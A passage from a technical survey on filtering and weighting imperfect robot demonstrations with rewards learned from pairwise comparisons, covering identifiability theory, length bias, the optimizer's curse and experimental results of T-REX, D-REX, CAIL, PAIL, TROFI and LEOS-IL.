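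Prediction error is the more useful target. According to *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012), learning a half-space in $d$ dimensions to an error of $\epsilon$ takes about $d/\epsilon$ random examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For ten features and a 1% error, that is around 1,000 comparisons, assuming all are answered correctly.

Choosing the pairs well can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each item has a known position in $d$-dimensional space and that a judge ranks items by their distance from an unknown ideal point. Linear scores are a special case. If $m$ of the $N$ possible pairs are chosen at random, the chance that the answers determine the full ranking is at most $(m/N)^d$. For 300 recordings and ten features, even a 50% chance would require at least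 93% of the 44,850 pairs. Their adaptive algorithm skips pairs whose order follows from earlier answers. On average it needs a constant multiple of $d \log n$ comparisons for $n$ items, and $d \log_2 n$ is about 82 in this example.

Filtering does not require the full ranking, however. A filter that keeps the top 100 recordings selects the same set even if the 250th and 251st are swapped. Random pairs are therefore less wasteful for selection than this theorem suggests.

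### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse what judges' answers would reveal about the reward if they answered every question infinitely often, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the judges' errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and they compare segments of every length, their answers determine the reward of every possible step.

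If the comparisons cover only complete recordings, they do not fully determine the reward. Without discounting, one can add $\psi(s') - \psi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\psi$ is any function that has the same value at all starting states and is zero at the end. This changes every recording's total reward by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. For example, let $\psi$ be 5 while the nut is in the gripper and 0 otherwise. The grasp then gains 5 points and the release loses 5, which leaves the ranking of whole recordings unchanged, but a segment that contains only the grasp scores 5 points higher. Comparisons of whole recordings can therefore support a filter on whole recordings while leaving the scores of segments arbitrary.

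Errors make a judge's answers more informative. A judge who picks one recording over another 88% of the time reveals a score gap of 2, while a judge who always picks it reveals only that its score is higher. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the errors having the assumed form. That dependence is a problem for exponential weights, which use the sizes of the gaps, but not for keeping the top $k$, which requires only the order.

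Knowing only the order of outcomes can mislead when luck affects them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if the prize is 9. In both cases, a judge who looks at outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so even error-free comparisons cannot show whether the gamble is worth taking.

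Filtering also has a weakness that better scores would not fix. In this example, with a prize of 9, the recordings with the highest true returns are all gambles that happened to win. A policy cloned from them would gamble every time and lose 0.5 on average, when it could have had 0.

### Learning a reward when no demonstrator is optimal

A reward can also be constrained without comparisons. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. Each limit rules out the rewards under which that demonstrator would fall further short than declared. The method keeps the rewards that satisfy every limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

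Two guarantees have been proved. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to come close to optimal behaviour. The second requires only that the demonstrators together expose every seriously wrong reward, even if all of them perform badly.

They tested the second case on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator could use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible under the recovered reward, so 0 is perfect. This gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits one reward to all the behaviour at once, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, a language model learned from five demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. It preferred the correct response to a nearly correct one 64% of the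 time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five, while the standard method averaged 32%.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a Bradley–Terry ranking can fail where their method succeeds. They construct datasets for which their error bound is arbitrarily small but the error of the ranking-based reward stays above a fixed constant. They do not establish how common such datasets are.

A more common problem for rankings is a tie between specialists, such as one operator who grasps quickly and another who places quickly. Ranking methods learn nothing from such a pair, whereas a method that uses the declared limits can learn from both. This would mainly help reinforcement learning, because a filter on whole recordings would still keep each operator's slow half.

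The approach depends on the declared limits, and a limit that is too strict excludes the true reward. People who assemble a mixed pool seldom know what the limits should be, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them in that case.

### Recordings of different lengths

Add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. The score of a recording with $T$ steps rises by $cT$, so the difference between two scores becomes

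$$\hat S(\tau_1) - \hat S(\tau_2) + c\,(T_1 - T_2)$$

The last term is zero for segments of equal length, so comparing them cannot determine $c$. T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, trains on segments of equal length.

Suppose recording A has 100 steps with an average reward of 0.5, and B has 150 steps with an average of 0.3. A has the higher total reward, 50 to 45. Adding a constant $c = 0.2$ to the reward at every step puts B ahead, 75 to 70. The order flips at $c = 0.1$, where B's 50 extra steps add 5 points and cancel A's lead.

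Knox and colleagues give the extreme case of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches its goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In selection, the same shift would rank the slowest recordings highest. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the constant is harmless if a robot takes the action with the highest learned value in each state, because every action gains the same amount. The constant matters only when a program adds up values over different numbers of steps.

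**Averaging per step.** Dividing each score by $T$ gives A 0.5 and B 0.3, and any $c$ raises both equally. But averaging ignores length even when length matters. With a true reward of −1 per step, every recording averages −1, so a 185-step success ties with a 357-step one. Averaging can also favour an unfinished attempt. If the final placement is slow and earns less per step than the earlier steps, a recording that stops before the placement has a higher average than one that completes it.

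**Comparing whole recordings.** If the two recordings differ in length, $c$ changes the predicted answer, so the data can determine $c$. Judges may add up the reward they see, or they may assess how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Knox and colleagues show that the two are equivalent if the task involves no chance and both recordings start in the same state and run to the end.

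Longer segments take more viewing time. A judge who watches 100,000 steps can compare 1,000 pairs of 50-step segments but only 200 pairs of 250-step recordings. *SP3O* (2026), on learning policies directly from segment comparisons, analyses the trade-off between short segments, which make judges guess what would have happened next, and long ones, which leave fewer samples and so make the estimates vary more. In simulations by Knox and colleagues on small grid tasks, longer segments, up to 20 steps, gave better results when the judge summed rewards. But the simulations held the number of comparisons fixed, so the longer segments also took more viewing.

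**Fixing a zero point.** Knox and colleagues set the reward to zero after a task ends and include segments that end early. In the example, A would then have 50 steps of zero reward after its real ones. Adding $c$ to only the real steps changes the comparison, so the answers can determine $c$. Without those segments, the usual model based on summed reward did much worse in their grid tasks, with both simulated and human answers. The fix assumes that judges place no value on time after the end, which could be wrong if finishing early frees the robot for other work.

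Christiano and colleagues shift rewards to an average of zero, which also fixes $c$, but the ranking then depends on the other recordings in the pool. If the pool contained only A and B, the average reward per step would be 0.38, and centring would put A ahead by 12 to −12. If many poor recordings lowered the average to −0.2, centring would add 0.2 to every step, and B would again lead by 75 to 70.

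### What an imperfect score costs

Let $X$ be the score and $Y$ the true return, each measured in standard deviations from the pool's average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

$$Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; e$$

where $e$ is random, averages zero and is independent of $X$. Selecting on $X$ tells us nothing about $e$, so the average true return of the selected recordings is $\rho$ times their average score. If a filter keeps the top fraction $p$, with cut-off $z$, that gives

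$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X > z] = \rho\,\frac{f(z)}{p}$$

where $f$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. For the top 10%, $z = 1.28$ and $f(z) = 0.1755$, so the result is $1.755\rho$.

Animal and plant breeders use the same formula to predict how much the next generation will improve. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023) gives it as the product of intensity, accuracy and spread. Intensity is the 1.755 above. Accuracy is the correlation between what breeders measure and an individual's breeding value, the part of its quality that it passes on to its offspring. Spread is the standard deviation of breeding values, which correspond here to true returns. If the recordings in a pool have nearly equal true returns, selection gains little even when the score is perfectly accurate.

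| Top 10% of the pool | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true return, in standard deviations above the pool's | 1.755 | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| Share of selected recordings below the pool's average | 0% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Share of the pool a perfect ranking could keep at the same quality | 10% | 14% | 31% |

At $\rho = 0.65$, two or three of the 30 recordings chosen from a pool of 300 would be worse than average. The last row may matter more in practice, because with a perfect ranking one could select three times as much data of the same average quality, and cloning often needs the extra data.

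These figures depend on a normal distribution, which mixed pools may not have. Suppose half the recordings come from a good operator and half from a bad one, and the score separates the two groups but is random within each. If the groups' averages are six within-group standard deviations apart, the overall correlation can still be 0.9. But the top 10% by score is then a random sample of the good operator's work, and its average quality is 0.95 pool standard deviations above the pool mean, not the 1.58 in the table. A correlation over the whole pool can therefore overstate how well a score separates the recordings near the top.

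### Why selected recordings look better than they are

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. For example, if three recordings are all worth zero and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

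The calculation above shows the same effect. If each score is the true return plus independent noise, in the same units as the true return, the top 10% have an average score of $1.755/\rho$ and an average true return of $1.755\rho$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the average score is 1.95 and the average true return is 1.58. At $\rho = 0.65$, they are 2.70 and 1.14, so more than half of the apparent gain is error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaces some of their simulated figures but confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values lie further apart.

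A high average score in the selected set is poor evidence that the filter worked, because selecting high-scoring recordings raises the average even when the scores are pure noise. A fairer test would compare selected recordings with rejected ones, based on judgments that were not used to fit the reward.

One can correct for the curse by multiplying each score's distance from the pool average by $\rho^2$. If every score is equally reliable, this leaves the order unchanged and only lowers the quality expected of the selected recordings. Less reliable scores, perhaps from recordings that look unlike any the judges compared, should shrink further towards the average. That can change which recordings the filter keeps.

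### A bound for exponential weights

Cao and colleagues prove a bound for their method, PAIL, which weights recordings exponentially by score. Let $\pi^h$ be the best of the policies that produced the pool, $D_h$ its recordings, and $D_l$ all the others. Their Theorem 4.3 limits how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi^h$ in true value $V$:

$$V^{\pi^h} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{4|D_l|}{1-\gamma}\, e^{-(\hat S^h_{\max} - \hat S^l_{\max})/\beta} + \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\Big(e^{(\hat S^h_{\max} - \hat S^h_{\min})/\beta} - 1\Big) + \frac{2\epsilon_{\text{EST}} + \epsilon_{\text{OPT}}}{1-\gamma}$$

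The first term is the quality error, which comes from weight on the inferior recordings. It grows with their number, $|D_l|$, and depends on how far the highest score in $D_h$ exceeds the highest in $D_l$. Shrinking $\beta$ makes this term fall towards zero only if the recording with the highest score in the whole pool comes from the best policy. If an inferior recording has the top score, the exponent is positive and shrinking $\beta$ makes the term grow without limit.

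The second term, the consistency error, depends on the range of scores within $D_h$. If the best policy's recordings have different scores, a small $\beta$ puts most of the weight on a few of them, which represent the policy less well than the full set. This term rises as $\beta$ shrinks and is zero only if all the scores in $D_h$ are equal.

The last term does not involve $\beta$. The term $\epsilon_{\text{EST}}$ measures how much the recordings in $D_h$ differ from the best policy's long-run behaviour, and $\epsilon_{\text{OPT}}$ measures how far the learner falls short of the closest possible match to the weighted data.

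The table illustrates the trade-off when there are 200 inferior recordings, the best policy's top recording leads by 10 points, and the range within $D_h$ is 0.1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The table gives the bound's first two terms as multiples of that maximum, so the bound is useless when they total more than 1.

| $\beta$ | Quality error | Consistency error | Total |
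|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 5.39 | 0.21 | 5.60 |

Even with this very clean separation, the theorem guarantees only that the shortfall is less than about half of the worst possible. With 200 inferior recordings, no $\beta$ gives a total below 1 unless the lead is at least 30 times the range within $D_h$. Random scoring errors alone make such a large lead unlikely. If the best policy supplied 100 recordings with independent normal errors, their scores would span about five standard deviations of the error, and the lead would have to exceed 150 standard deviations. The theorem shows which way each error moves with $\beta$, but it is too loose to predict performance.

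The bound also covers a different kind of imitation from behaviour cloning. PAIL trains the policy in the environment until the states it visits and the actions it takes match those in the weighted data. Behaviour cloning only trains the policy to predict recorded actions, and the bound has no term for the covariate shift that results.

### Real judges and neural networks

Most of these results assume that judges evaluate behaviour by its total reward. Knox and colleagues compare two cars, one speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit and one that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scraped car has lost any reward so far, but they suspect that most people would prefer it. They propose that judges respond to regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible from where it started. Regret predicted their human judges' answers better than total reward did.

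This mistake may do little harm to selection. In a deterministic task, the regret of a complete recording is the best achievable return from its starting state minus the return it achieved, so both models rank recordings with the same starting state in the same order. When starting states differ, regret may be better for filtering because it does not penalize a competent recording for starting with the nut further away. The two models can rank short segments differently, even from the same starting state, because most of a segment's consequences come after it ends.

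Judges can also depart from the Bradley–Terry model in ways that no single formula covers. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work what happens when the model of the judge is wrong. Their results assume unlimited data, which would remove noise but not bias.

Neural networks raise a separate problem, because the half-space results require features that stay fixed while the comparisons come in. Brown and colleagues note that these features can be the activations of a deep network, which works if the network is frozen. But a reward network normally learns its features from the same comparisons. An answer then no longer divides the parameter space along a flat boundary, and there is no obvious number of features $d$ to use in $d/\epsilon$. Many networks can fit the answers equally well but give different rankings of recordings that no judge has seen, and the theorems do not determine which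 network training will produce.

The formula converts the correlation $\rho$ into a loss of quality. The value of $\rho$ depends on the judges, the network and the pool, so it also has to be measured, using recordings whose true returns are known.

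## Simulations with known true returns

A ranking of human recordings is hard to check because their true returns are unknown. In a simulation, the program that runs the task also computes the reward, so researchers can measure the correlation $\rho$ between the recordings' scores and their true returns. They can also produce demonstrations at any level of skill and run the finished policy hundreds of times.

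Most of the experiments use old Atari video games or MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies such as Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant have to run forward as fast as possible. The best-known methods date from 2019 to 2024, and almost all of them go beyond selection by training the policy in the simulator, often for millions of steps. The five-step procedure only scores a pool of demonstrations, discards the low-scoring ones and clones the rest. The results of these methods are therefore good evidence about how accurate a learned reward can be, but only indirect evidence about filtering.

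### T-REX: from ranked recordings to reinforcement learning

To get demonstrations for T-REX in 2019, Brown and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the true reward and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, as it improved. For each Atari game, they recorded 12 full episodes played by checkpoints from different stages of training and ranked the recordings by true return.

Twelve recordings form only 66 pairs, so T-REX creates more training data from pairs of shorter segments. It picks two recordings at random, cuts a segment of the same length from each (50 to 100 observations), and labels the one from the higher-ranked recording as better. Repeating this gave 6,000 training pairs for most games. Some labels are wrong because a higher-ranked recording can include stretches of worse play, but T-REX relies on the large number of pairs to outweigh these errors. Short segments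 failed completely on the racing game Enduro, so the researchers instead used 2,000 pairs of full recordings with some observations removed.

T-REX also requires the segment from the better recording to start no earlier in the game than the segment from the worse one. Otherwise, some training pairs would compare the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one, and the bad game might well show more progress. The rule also encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on.

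The researchers then fitted a network to these pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. They blanked out the game score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't rely on them. For the MuJoCo bodies, they trained five networks on different random pairs, divided each network's output by its standard deviation, and averaged the results. Finally, they used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a new policy on the learned reward, for 50 million frames on each Atari game.

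| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. These figures come from the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates the method's performance, but most of the gaps are too large for that to explain.

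A policy can score highly even if the learned reward is inaccurate. Brown and colleagues also compared learned and true returns on further recordings, many of them much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in five games and less well in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. On Q*bert the policy still scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration, because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. On Hero, where the reward was also poor, the policy scored zero.

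On Pong, the learned reward gave higher values to long games that ended without a clear win or loss. The best demonstration lost by 6 points and the average one by almost 16, so within that pool a long game was probably a sign of a better player. A filter based on this reward might well have picked the right demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, however, optimised the same reward beyond the range of play in the pool, where a long game is no longer a good one. Christiano and colleagues had already seen the same failure, which in their case produced endless volleys.

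The MuJoCo results were also mixed. On HalfCheetah, T-REX learned a policy that covered a distance of 46.9 from the nine worst recordings, the best of which covered 12.5. On Ant, it had 40 recordings, the best of which covered 54.6, but its policy covered only 7.3. The learned reward correlated less closely with the true reward on Ant.

In a minor experiment, Brown and colleagues tried to improve a cloning method by training it on only the best demonstrations, but no cut-off worked better than using all of them. They suspect that filtering left too little data. The method also had to infer the demonstrators' actions from observations, so the result is weak evidence against filtering a larger pool that includes recorded actions.

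When trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best recording in three of five games. It failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve mazes and several competing aims. It also tolerated some wrong rankings, including many from paid raters.

### D-REX: rankings without a judge

Later in 2019, Brown and colleagues removed the need for ranked demonstrations with D-REX, which first clones a policy from unranked ones. It then runs that policy with added noise, replacing the policy's choice with a random action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. On Atari, they used five values of $\epsilon$ from 0.02 to 1 and recorded 20 games at each. D-REX ranks recordings made with less noise above those made with more, and passes the ranked recordings to T-REX.

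The method relies on noise making the policy worse, which it almost always did in the tests. The final policy beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the final policy's average score was −9.5 and the best demonstration's score was 14.

Noise also tends to end games early, so a reward learned this way might just reward staying alive. The researchers checked this by training another policy with a reward of 1 for every time step. D-REX did better than that policy in every game except Pong.

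D-REX has a more basic weakness when used to sort a pool of human recordings. It learns to tell steady behaviour from random jitter, but an inexperienced operator's mistakes are rarely random jitter. A long, smooth detour may score quite well under such a reward. Adding noise can also fail to make behaviour worse if the pool contains failures that are already worse than acting at random.

### CAIL: a weight for every action

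Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, used a small number of rankings to weight single actions. Their method, CAIL, gives each state–action pair a confidence $u(s,a)$ that measures how much the learner should imitate it.

CAIL builds on adversarial imitation. One network learns to tell the demonstrators' steps from the policy's, while the policy learns to produce steps that the network can't tell apart. The network also supplies a reward, and CAIL uses the ranked recordings to check it. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ for step sizes, each round makes three updates:

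$$\theta' = \theta - \eta_1 \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta, u)$$
$$u_{\text{new}} = u - \eta_2 \nabla_u L_{\text{out}}(\theta')$$
$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta_1 \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta, u_{\text{new}})$$

$L_{\text{in}}$ is the imitation loss on the weighted demonstrations, and $L_{\text{out}}$ measures how badly the network's reward misorders the ranked recordings. CAIL first makes a trial update to $\theta'$ to find how each weight affects the ranking error, then adjusts the weights before it makes the actual update to the network. For example, if imitating a detour makes the reward rank a bad recording above a good one, CAIL lowers the weight on the steps of that detour.

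Zhang and colleagues used pools of about 200 recordings and ranked 5% of them. On Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, CAIL's average return was −7.8, close to the −4.3 of an optimal policy. The next best method averaged −23.1, and T-REX, which was given the same rankings, averaged −66.4. CAIL also had the highest average on Ant and on a simulated arm that carries a bottle around an obstacle, but those leads could be due to chance ($p = 0.14$ and $0.10$). On a physical arm, CAIL completed the bottle task in all 100 trials, while the same imitation method without weights completed it in 33.

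The number of rankings made little difference to CAIL. On Reacher, it scored −8.0 with two ranked recordings and −7.8 with all 200, while T-REX improved from −83.7 to −27.2 over the same range. Two ranked recordings provide only one comparison, which seems too little information to sort a pool of 200, so something other than the rankings probably accounts for part of CAIL's advantage.

### PAIL: ten recordings and sixty comparisons

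PAIL, a 2024 method by Cao and colleagues, comes closest to scoring a pool of demonstrations and imitating the best ones. For each task, they took ten demonstrations from checkpoints whose returns fell within a set band, for example 35% to 85% of the best return. A scripted judge answered 60 comparisons, mostly between 100-step segments.

The learned reward is the average of three networks fitted to the answers. PAIL scores the ten recordings with this reward and weights them exponentially by score. It then uses adversarial imitation, as CAIL does, to train a policy to copy the weighted recordings.

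As the policy improves, it starts to behave better than anything in the pool. Every 100,000 steps, PAIL scores the policy's recent attempts and adds the three best to the demonstrations. The judge compares new pairs, chosen because the three networks disagree about them, and PAIL refits the reward and recalculates the weights. Training lasts a million steps.

Cao and colleagues compared PAIL with PEBBLE, which learns a reward from comparisons of its own attempts and maximises it by reinforcement learning. A variant, BC-PEBBLE, starts from a policy cloned from the demonstrations and also includes them in its comparisons. The table gives true returns on a scale from 0 to 1. On the MuJoCo tasks, 0 and 1 are the returns of the worst and best recordings from training an agent on the true reward.

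| | Five MuJoCo tasks, 60 comparisons | Same, 1,400 comparisons | Three other tasks, 60 comparisons | Same, 1,400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIL | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| PEBBLE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| BC-PEBBLE | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

The best demonstration averaged 0.68 on the MuJoCo tasks, and the average demonstration 0.50. Adversarial imitation without any comparisons reached 0.48, about the same as the average demonstration. PAIL beat the best demonstration in 16 of its 18 tests.

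Selection accounts for only part of that gain. When the researchers stopped adding new recordings on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, weighting alone brought the policy to about the level of the best demonstration in the original pool. The rest of the gain came from the policy's own attempts, which aren't available in a fixed pool of human recordings.

The constant $\beta$ in the weights affected performance as the theory predicts. On Walker2d, performance was best with $\beta$ at 7 or 15, while a much smaller value gave unstable and poor results. Performance fell gradually with larger values, and equal weights were clearly the worst of the larger settings. Cao and colleagues used values between 7 and 50, depending on the dataset. A good value is easy to find in a simulator with known true returns and much harder to find without those returns.

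The small number of comparisons is impressive, but the pool was also small. Ten recordings form only 45 pairs, so 60 comparisons are a lot, even if some involve recordings added later. On Walker2d, two comparisons raised the normalised return by almost 0.4 over using none, and the results stopped improving after about 20. A pool of 300 recordings with subtler differences would presumably need more.

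### The same reward away from the pool

Cao and colleagues also measured how closely PAIL's learned reward followed the true one on the demonstrations, including the attempts PAIL had added to them, and on behaviour PEBBLE and BC-PEBBLE produced during training.

| Correlation of PAIL's learned reward with the true reward | Demonstrations | PEBBLE's experience | BC-PEBBLE's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
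| Walker2d | 0.914 | 0.652 | 0.703 |
| Cheetah run | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.603 |

PAIL's reward was accurate enough to sort the demonstrations, but much less accurate on behaviour from outside the pool, where a reinforcement-learning agent spends most of its training. PEBBLE's reward did even worse on PEBBLE's own Walker2d experience, with a correlation of 0.099. These results are the most direct evidence in these experiments that choosing and optimising require different things of a reward.

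The drop may overstate the loss of accuracy somewhat, because errors of the same size produce a lower correlation when true rewards vary little. PEBBLE's Walker2d policy never got beyond a normalised return of about 0.05, so its experience probably consisted mostly of bad walking with similar true rewards. The figures also describe rewards rather than the total scores of recordings, so they can't be used directly as $\rho$ in the formula for the loss from an imperfect score.

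PEBBLE starts without demonstrations and learns its own reward, so the gap between its scores and PAIL's doesn't isolate the difference between selecting demonstrations with a reward and optimising that reward. BC-PEBBLE is a fairer comparison because it gets the same demonstrations and the same number of preference comparisons as PAIL, and it still averages less than half of PAIL's score on the MuJoCo tasks. A cleaner experiment would use the same fixed reward to weight the demonstrations in one run and as the objective for reinforcement learning in another.

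More comparisons narrowed the gap between PEBBLE and PAIL on some tasks but not others. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched PAIL on one of the three tasks outside MuJoCo and came much closer on the other two, but its score on Hopper fell from 0.78 to 0.29.

### When a meaningless reward does just as well

A simulation can also show whether an experiment tests the reward at all. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) took 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, replaced the true rewards with zeros or with each dataset's average reward, and trained policies as usual.

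On many datasets this made almost no difference. On one set of Hopper recordings of medium quality, the policy scored 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 with a constant. To compare tasks, the researchers expressed the loss as a percentage:

$$\frac{\text{score with true rewards} - \text{best uninformed score}}{\text{score with true rewards} - \text{worst uninformed score}} \times 100$$

The uninformed scores are those obtained with zero rewards, with average rewards and from a random policy. If any of them is higher than the score with the true rewards, the loss counts as zero. The loss was 2.5% on medium HalfCheetah recordings but 87% on a small maze. It was 20% or more on only five of the 17 datasets.

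This happens because the algorithm clones the recorded actions with weights $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so the algorithm becomes plain behaviour cloning. Cloning is already good enough on a dataset of expert recordings. The reward made a real difference when the data were random or came from many different tasks.

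A learned reward can therefore appear to succeed on such a benchmark even if it contains no information. But the result depends on the algorithm as well as the data. Omori and colleagues roughly doubled cloning's score on walking and running tasks by keeping only the best recordings, so knowing which recordings were good clearly helped there. A 2025 study supports the same conclusion.

*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) combined the T-REX reward with a different offline algorithm, one that maximises estimated value while staying close to the recorded actions. On 12 MuJoCo datasets from D4RL, where a score of around 100 means expert performance, the algorithm averaged 82.7 with true rewards, 36.3 with a constant reward and 25.0 with random ones. A fair test of a learned reward should include such controls, run with the same data and algorithm.

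Shin and colleagues then used a scripted judge to learn rewards for the five datasets where rewards mattered. On four of the five, choosing pairs on which several networks disagreed gave better policies than choosing pairs at random. On the small maze, five random comparisons followed by five chosen by disagreement reached 93.5% of the performance with true rewards, where 0% is the performance of a random policy. When all the pairs were random, the figure was 78.2%. They also taught a simulated robot to circle a maze from recordings that contained only short trips between random points. Filtering whole recordings could not have taught this behavior, because no recording showed a complete circle.

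### Why fewer rankings can look better

TROFI ranks some or all of a dataset's recordings by true return, learns a reward from the ranking, and uses that reward to label every step in the dataset. Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the recordings in each of 12 datasets. Ranking all the recordings gave the best policy on only three datasets, and the researchers did not explain why.

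| Share of recordings ranked | Average over 12 datasets | Medium HalfCheetah recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 82.3 | 48.2 |
| 10% | 80.9 | 53.8 |
| 5% | 80.3 | 55.1 |
| True rewards, no ranking | 82.7 | 48.2 |

On average, the share hardly matters. Much of the apparent advantage of small shares comes from picking the best share separately for each dataset, as the optimizer's curse would predict. The main result in *TROFI* has the same problem because it uses the best share for each dataset. This gives the learned reward an average score of 84.8, higher than that of the true reward. With any fixed share, the learned reward scores slightly lower than the true one.

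The HalfCheetah results are harder to dismiss because the score rises steadily as the number of rankings falls, and repeated training runs differed by less than one point. With 5% ranked, the policy outscores the one trained on true rewards. A finding by Sestini and colleagues may help explain this. When they applied a linear transformation to the true reward to make it resemble the learned one, the policy improved. A transformed reward can make it easier for the algorithm to estimate long-term value.

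If that is the reason, a better policy doesn't imply a better ranking. For recordings of equal length, multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves their order unchanged, so a filter that keeps the top $k$ would select the same recordings. For filtering, TROFI suggests only that a reward learned from a small ranked sample can be nearly as useful as one learned from the full ranking. On Hopper, a 5% sample was about ten recordings.

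TROFI also failed on a set of tasks in which a simulated hand opens doors, hammers nails and moves objects. It averaged 10.7 over 12 datasets, whereas plain cloning averaged 58.9. Using the true rewards instead of the learned ones gave 10.3, so the offline algorithm caused the failure. For someone with a good ranking for such a task, filtering the data and cloning what remains would work better.

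### Judging by who made the recording

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presented LEOS-IL, a more recent method that avoids most of the comparisons. It infers quality from the identity of the demonstrator, which many collections already contain.

The method assumes that every demonstrator mixes steps from the same good policy and the same poor policy, in different proportions. Demonstrator $i$ takes an initially unknown share $\alpha_i$ of steps from the good policy. A network learns to predict which demonstrator produced each step.

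Suppose two people supply equal numbers of steps, and the share of good steps is $\alpha_1 = 0.9$ for the first person and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$ for the second. A good step then comes from the first person with probability $0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9$, and a poor step comes from that person with probability 0.1. If good and poor steps look different, the network's estimate of who supplied a step shows whether the step is good. If both people had the same share of good steps, every estimate would be 50% and would not separate good steps from poor ones.

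Because the shares are unknown, LEOS-IL starts with random values, then alternates between fitting a score for each step given the current shares and setting each $\alpha_i$ to the fraction of that person's steps that score above one half. This can converge to the reverse of the truth, because the data fit equally well with "good" and "poor" swapped throughout. An expert's answers to a few questions determine which labelling is correct. The method then uses the score as a reward for reinforcement learning and keeps refining the score on the new behaviour.

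Pan and colleagues tested pools in which $\alpha_i$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and others in which it never exceeded 0.15. LEOS-IL beat the alternatives in both cases and performed about as well as methods trained on the good steps alone.

They also point out that optimising the score can go wrong even when the score is exactly right. The score measures how likely a step is to have come from the good policy, so a learner that maximises it may keep returning to a few very high-scoring steps instead of reproducing the whole behaviour. Ranking recordings by their average score would avoid this problem.

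The assumption of one shared good policy and one shared poor policy is doubtful for real operators. Two skilled people may grasp the same nut from different sides. The network can then tell them apart by style, and the method cannot distinguish this from a difference in quality. Comparisons take more work to collect, but the people making them judge quality directly.

### What scripted judges and saved checkpoints leave out

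A scripted judge can separate two segments whose true rewards differ by a fraction of a point, where a person would see no difference. Its labels also come from the same reward that is later used to evaluate the policy, so if that reward describes the task badly, neither the comparisons nor the final result will show it. And the judge compares segments by their total reward, while people may respond to how well the attempt is likely to end.

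PAIL still performed well when Cao and colleagues tested it with flawed scripted judges, including some that occasionally answered at random, were short-sighted, skipped difficult questions or declared ties. When the researchers varied the error rate, performance stayed stable up to about 10% and then declined. However, none of these judges was biased towards a particular style of movement. In a small pilot by Shin and colleagues, six people replaced the scripted judge, and the resulting maze policy scored 122.6, against 134.6 with true rewards. But there is little room for people to disagree about what counts as better when the task is to reach a point in a maze.

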